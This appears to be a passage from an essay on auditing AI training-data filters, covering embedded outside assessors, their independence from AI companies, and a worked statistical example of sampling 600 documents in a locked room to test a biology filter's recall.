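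In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose making such visits permanent. Outside assessors would have access comparable to that of employees who do similar work, and would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. At a minimum, they would examine the monitoring of internal agents, security controls on those agents, and whether models behave as intended. An appendix lists the integrity of training data as a possible addition, which would require assessors to work closely with the teams that build the models.

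Their proposal does include sampling the tasks used in reinforcement learning. They argue that this does the company relatively little harm, because such data is "mainly of concern when shared in bulk". That is only partly true of a pre-training corpus. A random sample of 600 documents would reveal the share of computer code in the corpus to within about three or four percentage points, and a competitor might value that. A single medical record or weapons protocol can also do harm.

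Charnock and colleagues suggest company-owned devices, limits on what notes can leave the building, and a waiting period before an assessor may join a competitor. Notes also carry a legal risk because a court might order an auditor to hand them over. For example, a court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach.

On-site work can also become expensive. The OpenAI investigation was supposed to take two days, and the AI tools that analysed about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million messages cost roughly $400,000. Reading a few hundred documents would be far cheaper, because people can do it without such tools.

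### Assessors who depend on the company

An assessor who hopes to be invited back has a reason to go easy on the company. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks that assessors have full control over their reports, no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings. Bak-Coleman (2026) replies in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the Forum's own members have close ties to the industry through their funders and staff. A second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), adds that the Forum's detailed standard cannot stop a company from using future access to influence current findings.

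Anthropic and OpenAI also sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, because they feared that findings could expose trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Goyal and colleagues note that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report on the Hugging Face break-in, and that the investigators had to keep to seven agreed questions. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

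Rotating assessors reduces their dependence on any one company, though few people have the necessary skills. A filter audit has an advantage here because its main findings are a few counts, such as "2 out of 200", which seem unlikely to reveal trade secrets. The two sides can agree beforehand that the auditor will publish the counts whatever they are, and that the provider may delete only descriptions of documents from the report.

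### Six hundred documents in a locked room

Suppose a provider uses a two-stage biology filter like the one in Deep Ignorance on 410 million documents. The word list catches 34.5 million, and the classifier removes 4 million of those. The provider publishes cryptographic commitments to the raw corpus, the filter and every decision. The auditor supplies a random seed only after the commitments are published. The seed selects 200 documents from each of three groups: those the filter removed, those the word list caught but the classifier kept, and those with too few listed terms to reach the classifier.

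The provider loads the 600 documents onto an offline computer in a locked room. The computer checks each one against the commitment. Before anyone reads them, software scans them for known abuse images, and the provider passes any matches to an organisation that may legally examine them. The provider might also withhold a document that another law forbids it to show. To stop the provider from hiding awkward documents this way, the auditor calculates the results twice, counting unread documents first as acceptable and then as prohibited.

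Two biologists separately read all 600 documents, under the same sort of rules as the lawyers at OpenAI. At five minutes per document, each of them needs 50 hours, or about seven working days. They are specialists, so they probably learn little from the hazardous texts, and they write down only a document's number, a verdict and a general description. A small sample is better for both privacy and security. EU data protection law, as Cen and Alur quote it, requires such measures to be "appropriate, necessary and proportionate", and giving an auditor 600 documents is much easier to justify than giving them a copy of the corpus.

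Suppose that the biologists can read every document and that they find the following.

| Group | Documents in group | Read | Prohibited | Plausible number of prohibited documents in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 4 million | 200 | 20 | 260,000–600,000 |
| Kept by the classifier | 30.5 million | 200 | 2 | 37,000–1.1 million |
| Never reached the classifier | 375.5 million | 200 | 0 | 0–5.6 million |

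The sample gives a poor estimate of recall. If the filter removed 400,000 prohibited documents, its recall could be anywhere from about 6% to 92%. But the sample is strong evidence against a provider's claim of 95% recall. At that recall, the filter would have missed only about 21,000 prohibited documents. Even if all of them were in the group the classifier kept, a sample of 200 would have less than a 1% chance of containing two or more.

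A few hundred documents can therefore refute a claim of high accuracy but cannot confirm one. Whether that is enough depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical test, whose starting assumption works like a legal presumption. If the law presumes that a filter is adequate until an auditor shows otherwise, this sample could be enough to settle the case. If the provider must prove that the filter's recall is at least 95%, even 600 perfect results would be far too few.

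The readers also learn why the filter missed the two documents. Perhaps both are forum posts that explain a laboratory method in everyday language. The auditor can then write a remote search for similar posts and run it on the whole corpus, a search nobody would have thought of before reading the two examples.

The visit can also provide good evidence for the execution claim, because the computer can re-run the filter on documents without anyone reading them. If it checks 300,000 random documents from the filtered corpus and the filter keeps every one, the auditor can be 95% confident that the corpus contains no more than about 4,100 documents that the filter should have removed under its own rules. This requires no zero-knowledge proofs, since the text never leaves the room. The auditor has to trust the computer, so it might be best for the auditor to buy one, bring it in and leave it for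 the provider to destroy.

Reading the sample adds little evidence about the specification claim, which the auditor can test by comparing the filter with the rule. If the two biologists often disagree, however, the rule may be too vague to apply. The visit cannot verify the training-use claim, because the provider could show the auditor this corpus and train on another. It also provides no evidence for the effect claim, because it does not involve testing a model.
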